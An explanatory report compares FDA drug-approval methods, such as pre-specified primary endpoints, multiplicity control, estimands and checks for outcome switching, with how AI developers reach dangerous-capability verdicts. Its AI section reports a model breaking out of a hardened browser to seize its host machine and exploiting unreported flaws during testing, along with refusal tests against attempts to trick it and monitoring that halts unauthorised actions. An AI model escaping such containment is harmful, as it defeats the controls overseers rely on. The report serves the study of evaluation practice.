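# Pre-specified primary endpoints and totality-of-evidence review in drug regulation as a model for AI capability evaluations

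## How drug approvals and AI capability verdicts are decided

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, which the company runs itself or pays others to run. Two practices make the results easier to trust. Before a trial starts, the company names its primary endpoint, the one outcome that will determine whether the trial succeeds. After the trial, FDA reviewers consider the totality of evidence, which means they weigh the result together with all the other relevant data on the drug.

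AI developers have begun to face a decision similar to drug approval. Before releasing a powerful model, they run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. The developer uses the results to reach a capability verdict, a stated conclusion on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. This threshold is the level of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Drug regulators have been working out how to reach such conclusions since 1962, while AI developers have been doing so for only a few years. How much AI developers can borrow from drug regulators depends on the details of both procedures.

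### A drug on trial

Suppose a company has tested a new glucose-lowering drug for type 2 diabetes on animals and now wants to test it on people. The company, which regulators call the sponsor, must first send the FDA the animal results, manufacturing details, its plan for the trials (the protocol), and information about the investigators, the doctors who will treat and measure the participants. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients, the agency then has 30 days to review the plan and can put the trial on hold if the risks to participants look unreasonable.

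Phase 1 trials test how much of a drug the body can tolerate. They take several months and involve 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials give the drug to up to several hundred patients. They provide more safety data and help the sponsor plan the next stage, but are too small to show whether the drug is beneficial. Phase 3 trials, the pivotal trials, test that in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25 to 30% through phase 3, so only six or seven in a hundred pass all three. A sponsor starting a pivotal trial has already spent years on a drug that will probably fail there, and has a strong interest in the trial succeeding.

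Patients in any trial can change for reasons unrelated to the drug. Some diabetics will eat better once a doctor is watching, and some will improve because they expect to. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued for public comment, describes the main features of trial design as ways to separate the drug's effect from such influences. A control group takes a placebo (a dummy pill) or an existing treatment for comparison. Randomisation assigns patients to groups by chance, so that the groups are similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Blinding keeps patients and investigators from knowing who is getting which treatment, but it can fail if the drug has effects that patients notice. Patients who guess that they are taking the drug may then walk further in a six-minute walking test. The FDA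 gives this as a case in which a randomised, blinded trial could still fail to count as evidence.

An endpoint is a precisely defined outcome that investigators measure. Clinical endpoints describe how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint, such as a blood marker, substitutes for a clinical endpoint, and the sponsor needs scientific grounds for thinking that changing the marker will help the patient. Diabetes trials, for example, commonly use a marker that reflects average blood glucose over the past few months.

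Suppose 300 patients take the drug and 300 take a placebo, and after six months the marker has fallen by 0.2 percentage points more in the drug group. This difference could be due to chance, because individual readings vary. If their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.2 points, the difference between the two group averages will typically be about 0.1 points away from its true value through chance alone (1.2 × √(2/300) ≈ 0.098). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference in the drug's favor at least as large as the observed one if the drug did nothing. Here it is about 0.02. For a difference of 0.15 points, it would be about 0.06.

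A type I error is concluding that a useless drug works. The sponsor sets the acceptable risk of this error before the trial, usually at 0.025, which is called "one-sided" because only differences in the drug's favour count. In the invented trial, the threshold is about 0.19 points, so a difference of 0.2 passes and 0.15 fails. If sponsors ran a thousand such trials on drugs that do nothing, about 25 would pass, assuming each trial had one chance to succeed. More would pass if each trial could succeed on any of several outcomes, a problem called multiplicity. The probability that this particular drug is useless differs from the p-value because it also depends on how promising the drug was beforehand and on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect.

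To support approval, a statistically significant effect must also be clinically meaningful in the FDA's judgment. In a large trial, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. Reviewers might well question whether a 0.2-point difference justifies taking a pill every day.

### The legal standard

From 1938 until 1962 the FDA approved drugs for safety alone, and a manufacturer could start selling a drug if the agency failed to act within 60 days. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, an anniversary history, traces the change to Senate hearings that began in 1959. Senator Estes Kefauver was at first interested in high prices and extravagant advertising. Thalidomide, a sedative, then caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it under the old law because the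 safety data were thin, but the best-known change in the new law concerned effectiveness. From October 1962 manufacturers had to prove that their drugs worked, with evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. They also could no longer sell a new drug without the FDA's explicit approval.

To be approved in the United States, a drug needs substantial evidence of effectiveness. The U.S. Code defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its labelling claims. The definition requires both a kind of study and a human judgment about what the study shows. It does not mention p-values or primary endpoints. Sponsors and the FDA use these to try to meet the standard, but clearing the 0.025 significance threshold does not by itself satisfy the law.

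The word "investigations" is plural, and the older guide for patients still calls for two large controlled trials from a sponsor. In 1997 Congress also allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation together with confirmatory evidence (data from outside the main trial that support its result), if the agency decides that the relevant science makes them sufficient. The 2026 draft guidance puts this single-trial route first.

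A drug needs substantial evidence of effectiveness to be approved, but that evidence alone is not enough. The U.S. Code lists seven grounds on which the government must refuse a drug, and lack of this evidence is only one. Others include poor manufacturing controls and misleading labelling, and several concern safety. The applicant has the burden of showing safety, because the government must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. No drug is free of side effects, so "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the FDA may want a larger and more certain benefit from a drug with greater risks. Even if trials proved that the diabetes drug lowers glucose, the FDA could still refuse it because it damages the liver.

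### Review and decision

If the pivotal trial goes well, the sponsor files a new drug application, which must include reports on all its studies, from the animal work onwards, and not just the successful ones. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. Reviewers then have 6 to 10 months to reach a decision, according to *Step 4* of the FDA's guide for patients. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Each writes a separate evaluation, which a supervisor checks.

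The FDA relies on the sponsor's data instead of repeating the trials. It sends inspectors to the clinics to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld results, and they compare what the investigators reported with the patients' medical records. In an older account, the agency said it conducted 300 to 400 of these inspections a year and found numerous or serious deviations in about 3% of them.

When a drug raises hard questions, the FDA may convene an advisory committee of outside experts, including a patient representative, and let the public comment. The committee only advises; the review team makes a recommendation and a senior FDA official decides. If the FDA refuses approval, it sends a "complete response letter" that gives the reasons, and the sponsor can then supply more data, ask for a hearing or withdraw the application. A sponsor can also challenge a formal refusal in a federal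 appeals court.

### An AI model, from threat model to release

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An assessment of such a model begins with a threat model, which describes who might use the model to do harm and what currently hinders them. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model that includes its safety test results, focuses first on novices who want to create a known severe threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that these novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge of how to make an experiment work and how to find out why it failed. A model that gives them meaningful help reaches OpenAI's High threshold. The higher Critical threshold is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people.

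OpenAI can hardly ask novices to make a pathogen and count how many succeed. It uses four sets of questions about laboratory work as a proxy for the real danger, somewhat as a drug trial uses a blood marker as a proxy for a patient's health. It based the threshold for each set on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
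|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Faults in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions that could serve good or bad ends, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. On the third test, Astra falls well short of the threshold without this adjustment and clears it easily with it, so the scoring rule decides the result. A low score may also reflect too little elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting tools but still regards its evaluations as a lower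 bound on what the model might do.

OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology after it scored above the cutoff on three of four tests. It called this a precaution and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It also suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to distinguish between models. The cutoffs are only "indicative", and no single test served as a primary endpoint. OpenAI also drew on outside testing, testers' attempts to get harmful help from the model, and earlier uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Astra fell short on all four tests for the Critical threshold in biology.

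OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra's hacking ability in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. To reach that level, a model must be able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or to plan and carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and continued testing. The model scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. While working on it, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened web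 browser and took control of the host machine. By 1 September, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

Under OpenAI's policy, that verdict called for stronger safeguards but did not bar release, and the company judged in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI had also added monitoring that could halt unauthorised actions, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra was available two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Anthropic, a rival developer, divides access differently. Its *Introducing Claude Fable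 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model in two forms: Fable, which is for everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply through a verification programme.

Outsiders helped evaluate Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied the virology questions, scientists with doctorates took some of the tests to provide a human comparison, and OpenAI committed to letting government agencies and safety organisations test the model. But OpenAI wrote the threat model, chose the tests and thresholds, interpreted the scores, judged its own safeguards, decided on release and published the account. In the diabetes case, the sponsor would have done roughly the first half of these tasks and the FDA the rest.

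### The interested party

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI capability evaluations, complain that developers' reports often omit basic details of method, and that staff carry out and review evaluations under intense commercial time pressure. They want developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. One of their warnings from other industries is Vioxx, a medicine whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data on heart risks for five years before the drug left the market. Vioxx had passed FDA review, so having a regulator does not eliminate the problem. Self-assessment can also go against the assessor's interests, as when the Critical verdict on Astra delayed OpenAI's own product. But Astra's hacking results were clear, so they reveal little about how the company would interpret ambiguous scores a week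 before a launch. Drug sponsors and AI developers both have a lot of money at stake when they test their own products, and someone must then interpret the results.

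## Fixing the primary endpoint and success criterion before a trial

A drug sponsor decides much of how it will interpret a trial before it has any results. The usual procedure comes from FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States developed together. The sponsor chooses an endpoint, defines the effect it wants to estimate, sets the error rates and the number of patients, writes down the analysis and discusses all of this with the regulator. It then finalises the plan before anyone analysing the trial learns which patients took the drug. The principles are recommendations, and a sponsor may propose another approach if it can still meet the legal standard.

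### Choosing the endpoint and the control

A trial should normally have one primary endpoint, and the protocol should define it exactly as the statisticians will use it. The FDA gives "mortality" as an example of too vague a definition. A sponsor could compare the share of patients alive after two years or how long patients survived over the whole trial. A drug that delays deaths by a few months without preventing them might succeed on one measure and fail on the other. For a diabetes drug, "better glucose control" could mean the average change after six months, the slope through monthly readings, or the share of patients who get below a target. A sponsor that left the choice open could calculate all three and report the best result.

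When no single event is common enough to study, trials of heart drugs often use a composite endpoint, which counts whichever of heart attack, stroke or death happens first in each patient. This produces more events, so the trial can be smaller, but the total can mislead if the drug mainly affects the mildest component. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes a kidney trial, RENAAL, whose composite consisted of death, end-stage kidney disease and a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney damage. Doublings made up 52% of first events and deaths 29%. The FDA wants sponsors to report each component separately, because a favourable total could hide a rise in deaths.

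Diabetics want to avoid blindness, kidney failure and heart attacks, but these take years to develop, so the invented trial measures a blood marker. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints where they are feasible and expects a sponsor to justify a surrogate like this with three kinds of evidence: a plausible biological link between the marker and the disease, patient studies showing that the marker predicts who falls ill, and trials showing that when a treatment changes the marker, the clinical outcome changes to match.

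A marker's ability to predict a disease is weak evidence that changing the marker will prevent the disease. Nicotine-stained fingers predict lung cancer, for example, but scrubbing them does not prevent it. Even a marker that is part of how the disease develops can mislead, because a drug may have other effects. A drug that lowers glucose might also strain the heart. According to the FDA, many treatments with excellent effects on a proposed surrogate marker have turned out to harm patients, and some have helped patients without changing the surrogate. Evidence supporting a surrogate for one drug may not apply to another drug that works differently. Reviewers also need to know how many heart attacks a 0.2-point fall in a marker prevents before they can weigh that fall against the drug's side effects.

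The FDA accepts validated surrogates for ordinary approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval if the drug meets further conditions. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as FDA officials, cite the cancer drug imatinib as a success. The agency approved it in 2001 based on blood counts, and national death rates later changed dramatically as doctors adopted it. This well-chosen example shows that a surrogate can predict benefit, but one success is not enough to estimate how often surrogates do so.

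A trial measures a drug's effect by comparing the treated group with a control group, so a weak control can make the result uninformative even when the endpoint is good. If effective diabetes drugs already exist, beating a placebo shows only that a new one is better than nothing. Beating an obsolete drug may show little more. Prasad and Makary concede that critics have faulted the FDA for approving drugs based on comparisons with treatments Americans no longer use.

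In a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor sets out to show that a new drug is no worse than an established one. The protocol must state a margin, the largest loss of effect that would be acceptable. Suppose the margin is 0.3 points and the new drug does 0.1 points worse. With 300 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) extends to a loss of about 0.29 points, and the drug just passes. With 75 per group, it extends to 0.48 and the drug fails, although the difference between the drugs is not statistically significant. A non-significant difference therefore doesn't prove equivalence, since a trial can produce one just because it is small. A drug can also pass more easily if the trial is run carelessly, because missed doses, dropouts and poor measurements tend to make the groups look alike. The groups would also look alike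 if neither drug worked.

### Defining the effect to be estimated

Besides naming an endpoint, a trial's sponsor has to decide how to handle patients who stop taking the drug, start another one or die. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the older principles, asks sponsors to do this by defining an estimand, a precise description of the effect the trial is meant to estimate. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists an estimand's five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure (such as a difference between averages) and the handling of intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and either change what later measurements mean or make them impossible.

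Suppose 60 of the 300 patients on the diabetes drug stop taking it because of nausea. The other 240 improve by 0.5 points on average, the 60 do not improve, and the placebo group improves by 0.1. If the sponsor compares everyone as randomised, the drug group's average improvement is 0.4 and the effect is 0.3. If it asks what would have happened had nobody needed to stop, and assumes that the 60 would have responded like the rest, the effect is 0.4. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The addendum describes five strategies:

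| Strategy | How a patient who stops because of nausea counts |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The final reading counts as usual, on or off the drug |
| Hypothetical | Statisticians estimate the reading the patient would have had without stopping |
| Composite variable | Stopping counts as a treatment failure |
| While on treatment | Only readings up to the day of stopping count |
| Principal stratum | The comparison covers only people who could tolerate the drug |

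The last strategy is hard to apply because nobody knows which placebo patients would have tolerated the drug. Comparing the patients who finished in each arm does not solve this, since those two groups may differ in other ways.

The FDA is doubtful about hypothetical estimates that disregard side effects. No doctor can prescribe the diabetes drug without its nausea, and being unable to tolerate a drug is itself a bad result. A hypothetical strategy makes more sense for rescue medication. For ethical reasons, placebo patients whose glucose climbs too high will get another drug, which makes their final readings look good. Under a treatment policy strategy, this shrinks the trial drug's apparent effect, so a sponsor might reasonably ask what the difference would have been without the rescue. There is still no settled practice on which events a sponsor must specify. EIWG (2025), in questions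 to the working group behind E9, noted no consensus on whether to choose them by how often they occur or by how much they matter clinically.

A patient who stops taking the drug can still stay in the trial and come in for a blood test, which a treatment policy estimate requires. If the patient never returns, the statisticians must make an assumption about the missing reading. They should plan before the trial to check how much their conclusion depends on that assumption. Suppose 30 of the 300 patients on the drug never return, and the estimated effect is 0.3 points if they did as well as the others. Suppose also that the result stays statistically significant until the effect falls below about 0.19 points. Since the missing patients are a tenth of the group, they would have to have done about 1.1 points worse than the rest, on average, for the result to lose significance. Reviewers can then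 judge whether that is believable.

### Setting the error rates and the number of patients

Sponsors by convention accept the usual 2.5% risk of a type I error and a 10 to 20% risk of a type II error, which means missing a real effect of a given size. A trial with that type II risk has 80 to 90% power. The sponsor must state the effect size it wants to detect, which can be the smallest effect that would matter to patients, or the effect it expects if that is larger.

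These choices determine the number of patients. For a difference between two averages, each group needs about

n = 2 × s² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

patients, where s is the standard deviation and d the difference to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the 0.025 significance level and the 1.28 from 90% power. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes about 336 patients per group. Detecting 0.2 points takes about 757, and halving the difference always quadruples the number.

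A trial with 300 patients per group would have about 86% power if the true effect were 0.3 points, but only 53% if it were 0.2. A sponsor that optimistically plans for an effect of 0.5 points will recruit about 121 patients per group, and its trial will then fail about half the time if the true effect is 0.3. The FDA therefore asks sponsors to base their assumptions on earlier data and to show how the required number of patients changes if those assumptions are wrong. If readings vary more than expected during the trial, the sponsor can recruit more patients, provided it calculates how many it needs without looking at the two groups separately.

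### Several chances to succeed

A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test at the 0.025 level. If the sponsor tests ten independent endpoints and counts success on any of them, that chance rises to about 22% (1 − 0.975^10). With two endpoints it is about 5%, and with three about 7%. Real endpoints usually overlap, since patients whose glucose falls may also lose weight, so the increase may be smaller.

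Having several endpoints raises the risk of a false positive only when success on any one of them is enough. In a migraine trial, a sponsor may have to show an effect both on pain and on the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Requiring both gives an ineffective drug no extra chances, but it makes an effective drug less likely to succeed. With 80% power on each of two independent endpoints, the chance of success on both is 64%. The FDA does not let sponsors compensate by relaxing the significance level for each endpoint, and suggests larger trials instead. In a burn trial, by contrast, either faster healing or less scarring might be enough, and the sponsor then has to correct for having two chances.

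Suppose the diabetes trial has four endpoints, and the sponsor wants to keep the chance of any false success at 0.025. The one-sided p-values below are in the order the sponsor planned to test the endpoints.

| Endpoint | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose marker | 0.004 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Body weight | 0.007 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Blood pressure | 0.030 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
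| Quality of life | 0.011 | Fail | Pass | Not tested |

The Bonferroni method divides the 0.025 equally among the four endpoints, so each must have a p-value below 0.00625. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 0.025, however the endpoints are related. Only the glucose marker meets the stricter threshold. The threshold also reduces power, so the sponsor would need about 36% more patients to keep 90% power for one endpoint.

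The Holm method tests the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest, 0.004, passes the same 0.00625 threshold. The next, 0.007, passes against 0.025 divided by three, about 0.0083. Then 0.011 passes against 0.0125, and 0.030 fails against 0.025. Relaxing the threshold after each success is legitimate. If the glucose result is real, only three endpoints can still produce a false success, so the method can divide the whole allowance among them. If it is false, the trial has already made an error, and a second error would not change the chance of making at least one.

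Fixed-sequence testing applies the full 0.025 threshold to each endpoint in turn and stops at the first failure. The glucose marker and body weight pass but blood pressure fails, so the sponsor may not claim an effect on quality of life, despite its p-value of 0.011. The threshold needs no correction for multiple endpoints, because the sponsor can make a false claim only if the first endpoint that the drug doesn't affect passes by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

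The order matters. If the sponsor had put blood pressure first, it could have claimed nothing. The FDA gives the example of a trial whose first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and whose second has one of 0.001. The second result does not count, although it would have passed under Bonferroni. The data are the same either way, but a sponsor that could drop the failed endpoint and keep the good one would have had two chances at the full significance level, and the 2.5% limit would no longer hold. Each of the three methods is sound only if the sponsor chooses it before seeing the p-values, because choosing afterwards would let it pick the method that gives a favourable result.

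Sponsors usually name one primary endpoint and treat others as secondary, testing them only if the primary succeeds. The FDA wants the limit on the chance of a false positive to cover primary and secondary endpoints together. Exploratory endpoints need no correction for multiple testing, because the sponsor does not draw conclusions from them.

### Two trials, and how plausible the drug was

For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful trials. The statistical reason is that few ineffective drugs pass twice by chance. If sponsors test 10,000 inert drugs in one trial each, about 250 (2.5%) will pass. If they test those 250 again, about six will pass. But requiring two trials costs more and rejects more good drugs. If each trial has 90% power, a drug that works has only an 81% chance of passing both. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a single pivotal trial at between 30 and 150 million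 dollars.

The fall from 250 to six assumes that chance is the only source of error and that it affects each trial independently. If both trials use the same misleading surrogate, or patients in both can guess which treatment they are getting, both can be wrong for the same reason. The FDA therefore considers that two trials of different design may be more persuasive than an exact repeat. For example, a sponsor could test a diabetes drug once in patients who rely on diet and exercise and once in patients already taking two or three other drugs. Prasad and Makary argue that even four trials can mislead if the control is poor, the endpoint is dubious, the power is too low or the sponsor wrote the analysis plan afterwards.

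They also object that inert drugs are the wrong starting point. Modern sponsors usually know a good deal about how a drug works before they begin a pivotal trial, and this changes how much a positive result should convince anyone. Suppose sponsors run 1,000 trials with 90% power at the 0.025 level, on drugs of which half really work. Of the 500 that work, 450 pass. Of the 500 that do not, about 12 or 13 pass. A positive result is then right about 97% of the time. If only 100 of the 1,000 drugs work, 90 of them pass, along with about 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones, and a positive result is right only 80% of the time. In general,

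chance that a positive result is right = prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × level)

where the prior is the chance, before the trial, that the drug works.

A second success raises the 80% to above 99% but adds less than three percentage points to the 97%. One trial may therefore be enough for a promising drug but not for one that is unlikely to work. For an unlikely drug, a sponsor could instead run one trial at a stricter significance level. With a prior of 10%, reaching 97% would require a level of about 0.003, and about 56% more patients to keep the power at 90%. Low power also makes positive results less reliable, because fewer good drugs pass while just as many useless ones do. At 50% power and a prior of 10%, a positive result is right only about 69% of the time. If uncorrected multiplicity gives a useless drug a 22% chance of passing and only one drug in ten works, at most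 a third of the positive results can be right, even if every good drug passes.

Nobody knows the prior probability that a particular drug works, and its sponsor has an incentive to overestimate it. The FDA's figure that 25 to 30% of drugs get through phase 3 offers a rough check. If all the failures were failures to show effectiveness and every trial had 90% power, between a quarter and a third of the drugs would work, and a single positive trial would be right about 93 or 94% of the time. Since some drugs fail for other reasons, such as safety, the share that work may be higher. The FDA may expect a stricter significance level where the earlier evidence is weak, and it accepts a looser one in some circumstances.

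In a Bayesian analysis, statisticians express the earlier evidence as a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible effects, and then update it with the trial's data. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a draft published for comment in January, covers using these methods to reach a trial's main conclusion, including "borrowing" data from earlier trials. The FDA considers the methods especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where patients are few.

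Suppose the diabetes drug, already tested in adults, goes into a trial with 60 children per group and lowers the marker by 0.3 points more than the placebo. The one-sided p-value is about 0.09, so the trial fails the ordinary test. Now suppose the sponsor uses the adult results as a prior centred on an effect of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that the drug works in children is then about 98%, which passes if the success criterion is 97.5%. With an equally wide prior centred on zero, the same data give only 82%, which fails. If the sponsor could choose its prior after seeing the data, it could pick one that makes the trial pass.

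A prior fixed in advance can still be too generous. With the adult prior, the children's trial would succeed about 10% of the time even if the drug did nothing in children, four times the usual rate. Statisticians call such figures a design's operating characteristics, and can often calculate them by simulating thousands of trials. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) takes the central message of the FDA's draft to be that sponsors must justify a Bayesian design with explicit success criteria, carefully chosen priors and operating characteristics worked out beforehand. Once reviewers know the false-success rate is 10%, they can decide whether that is acceptable given how far they trust adult results as a guide to children.

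### Writing the plan and agreeing it with the regulator

The protocol contains the main features of the analysis, and a separate statistical analysis plan gives the technical detail, ideally enough for an outsider to reproduce the main analysis exactly. The plan specifies which patients to include, how to fill in missing readings, what to do with extreme values, whether to adjust for age or starting glucose, and which subgroups to examine. If left open, even a few of these seemingly minor choices allow many different analyses. Two ways of selecting patients, three ways of treating missing readings and two ways of handling extreme values make twelve, and a sponsor could run them all and publish the most favorable.

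Analysing only the patients who took a drug as directed can change a trial's result. In the invented trial, this leaves out the 60 patients who stopped because of nausea and raises the effect from 0.3 to 0.4 points. It also undoes the randomisation, because it selects patients in the drug group but not in the placebo group. For trials meant to show that a drug is better than its control, the FDA therefore wants the main analysis to include everyone who was randomised, or as close to that as possible.

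Sponsors should discuss their approach with the FDA early, and no later than a meeting at the end of phase 2, before the expensive trials begin. For a Bayesian design, the two sides should agree on the prior and the success criterion at this stage. A sponsor can then find out that the agency rejects its surrogate endpoint before spending tens of millions of dollars on it. The discussion also commits the FDA's reviewers to a position on the design before either side knows which choices will favour the drug. The agency can still decline to approve the drug, since its final judgment depends on the full application.

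### Locking the plan and recording changes

Between the last patient's last visit and the analysis, the statisticians can examine the data with the treatment labels hidden. If this blind review shows that some readings are implausible or that a planned method does not suit the data, they can still change the plan. Because they cannot tell which patients took the drug, they cannot easily bias the result in its favour. They then finalise the plan before breaking the blind, and record the date of each step. The FDA treats an analysis as confirmatory only if the protocol, including its amendments, provided for it.

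Testing the results during a trial creates more chances to succeed. If a sponsor tests the same endpoint at five evenly spaced points, each time at the 0.025 level, and stops as soon as it passes, a useless drug will succeed about 7% of the time. Sponsors of trials that may stop early therefore set rules in advance that require stronger evidence at the early looks. An independent committee often examines the interim results and tells the investigators only whether to continue, stop or change the trial, because staff who knew that the drug was doing well might recruit or assess later patients differently.

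Long trials sometimes have to change for good reasons. Other research may show that certain patients should not take part, or so few people may qualify that recruitment stalls. The sponsor should then amend the protocol without breaking the blind and explain how the change affects the analysis. Changing the estimand is more serious because it changes the question the trial is meant to answer, and the FDA warns that this can reduce the trial's credibility. The final report should state whether each analysis was in the original plan, added while the sponsor was still blinded, or added after the results were known.

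Redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding is almost never acceptable. Suppose the primary endpoint, a glucose marker, improves by only 0.15 points (p = 0.06), and the sponsor then notices that the share of patients reaching a glucose target differs between groups (p = 0.01). The second result would be convincing if the sponsor had planned the test. An unplanned result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many other measures the sponsor would have tried if this one had failed, so nobody can calculate the chance of a false success. A sponsor that reports the target as its main result and omits the marker has switched outcomes, and outsiders can detect this only if they can see the original plan.

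## Checking reported outcomes against the registered plan

FDA reviewers have the sponsor's protocol and can see whether an analysis follows it. Doctors mostly learn about a trial from a journal article, and before public trial registries they had no plan to compare it with. The first two large registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN Registry, opened in 2000, according to the systematic review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made pre-registration a condition of publication in its members' journals, so investigators had to post their endpoints publicly, with a date, before recruiting patients.

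### Forms of outcome switching

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those in the plan without disclosing the change. Suppose the registry entry for the diabetes drug names the average change in the glucose marker at six months as the primary endpoint. The secondary endpoints are body weight and the share of patients who reach a glucose target. The table shows how the sponsor's article could depart from this plan. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals, and the last column shows how common each form was in that study.

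| Form | In the diabetes article | Share of the 76 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the timing | The marker at three months replaces the marker at six | 42% |
| Dropping | The marker does not appear | 28% |
| Promoting | The share reaching the target becomes the primary endpoint | 17% |
| Demoting | The marker appears as a secondary endpoint | 8% |
| Adding | A measure that was not in the plan becomes the primary endpoint | 5% |
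| Redefining | The target keeps its name but becomes easier to reach | Not counted separately |

One article can combine several of these. The 2023 systematic review gives the example of a device for treating tremor. The registered primary endpoint was the severity of complications at the time of the procedure, and the effect on tremor, followed for up to about 12 months, was secondary. The article instead reported improvement in hand tremor at three months as the primary endpoint, which turned a safety trial into an effectiveness trial with a time point that nobody had singled out in advance.

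### Carrying out the check

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) describes a procedure that others can repeat. The checker first looks for the endpoints that the investigators specified before the trial began. The best source is a protocol dated before the trial started, but a later one is acceptable if its change log shows the original endpoints. If neither is public, the checker uses the last version of the registry entry from before the start date.

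The checker next lists every primary and secondary endpoint in that plan, including when the investigators intended to measure it. They then read the whole article and its appendices, mark where each endpoint appears and whether it has kept its primary or secondary status, and note any outcome that was not in the plan. Finally, the checker looks for a statement that the investigators changed an endpoint, with their reasons. A declared change counts as correct reporting under CONSORT, a set of guidelines for trial reports that 585 journals endorse. In the COMPare project, a second researcher verified each assessment and a senior academic then repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess.

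The registry history matters because investigators can update an entry at any time. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) covers every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials at German university hospitals. In 8% of these trials, the investigators changed the primary endpoint in the registry after the results were published. The researchers also read the articles for a random sample of 292 trials. In 14% of the sample, the primary endpoint in the latest entry matched the article, and only older versions of the entry showed that it had changed.

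In 55% of the sample, a primary endpoint changed in some way after the trial began, and only 2 of those 161 articles mentioned the change. The 55% includes small clarifications, such as adding that family members would record a patient's seizures. Major changes, in which investigators added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary endpoint, affected 23%. The check also requires judgment. When two of Holst's reviewers compared the same article with its registry entry, their agreement before discussion was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because many articles did not clearly identify a primary endpoint.

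### The COMPare project

Between 19 October and 30 November 2015, Goldacre's team checked every trial in five leading medical journals as it was published. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies, and the team sent the journal a short correction letter for each of these.

| Journal | Trials | Primary endpoints reported correctly | Secondary endpoints reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
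|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
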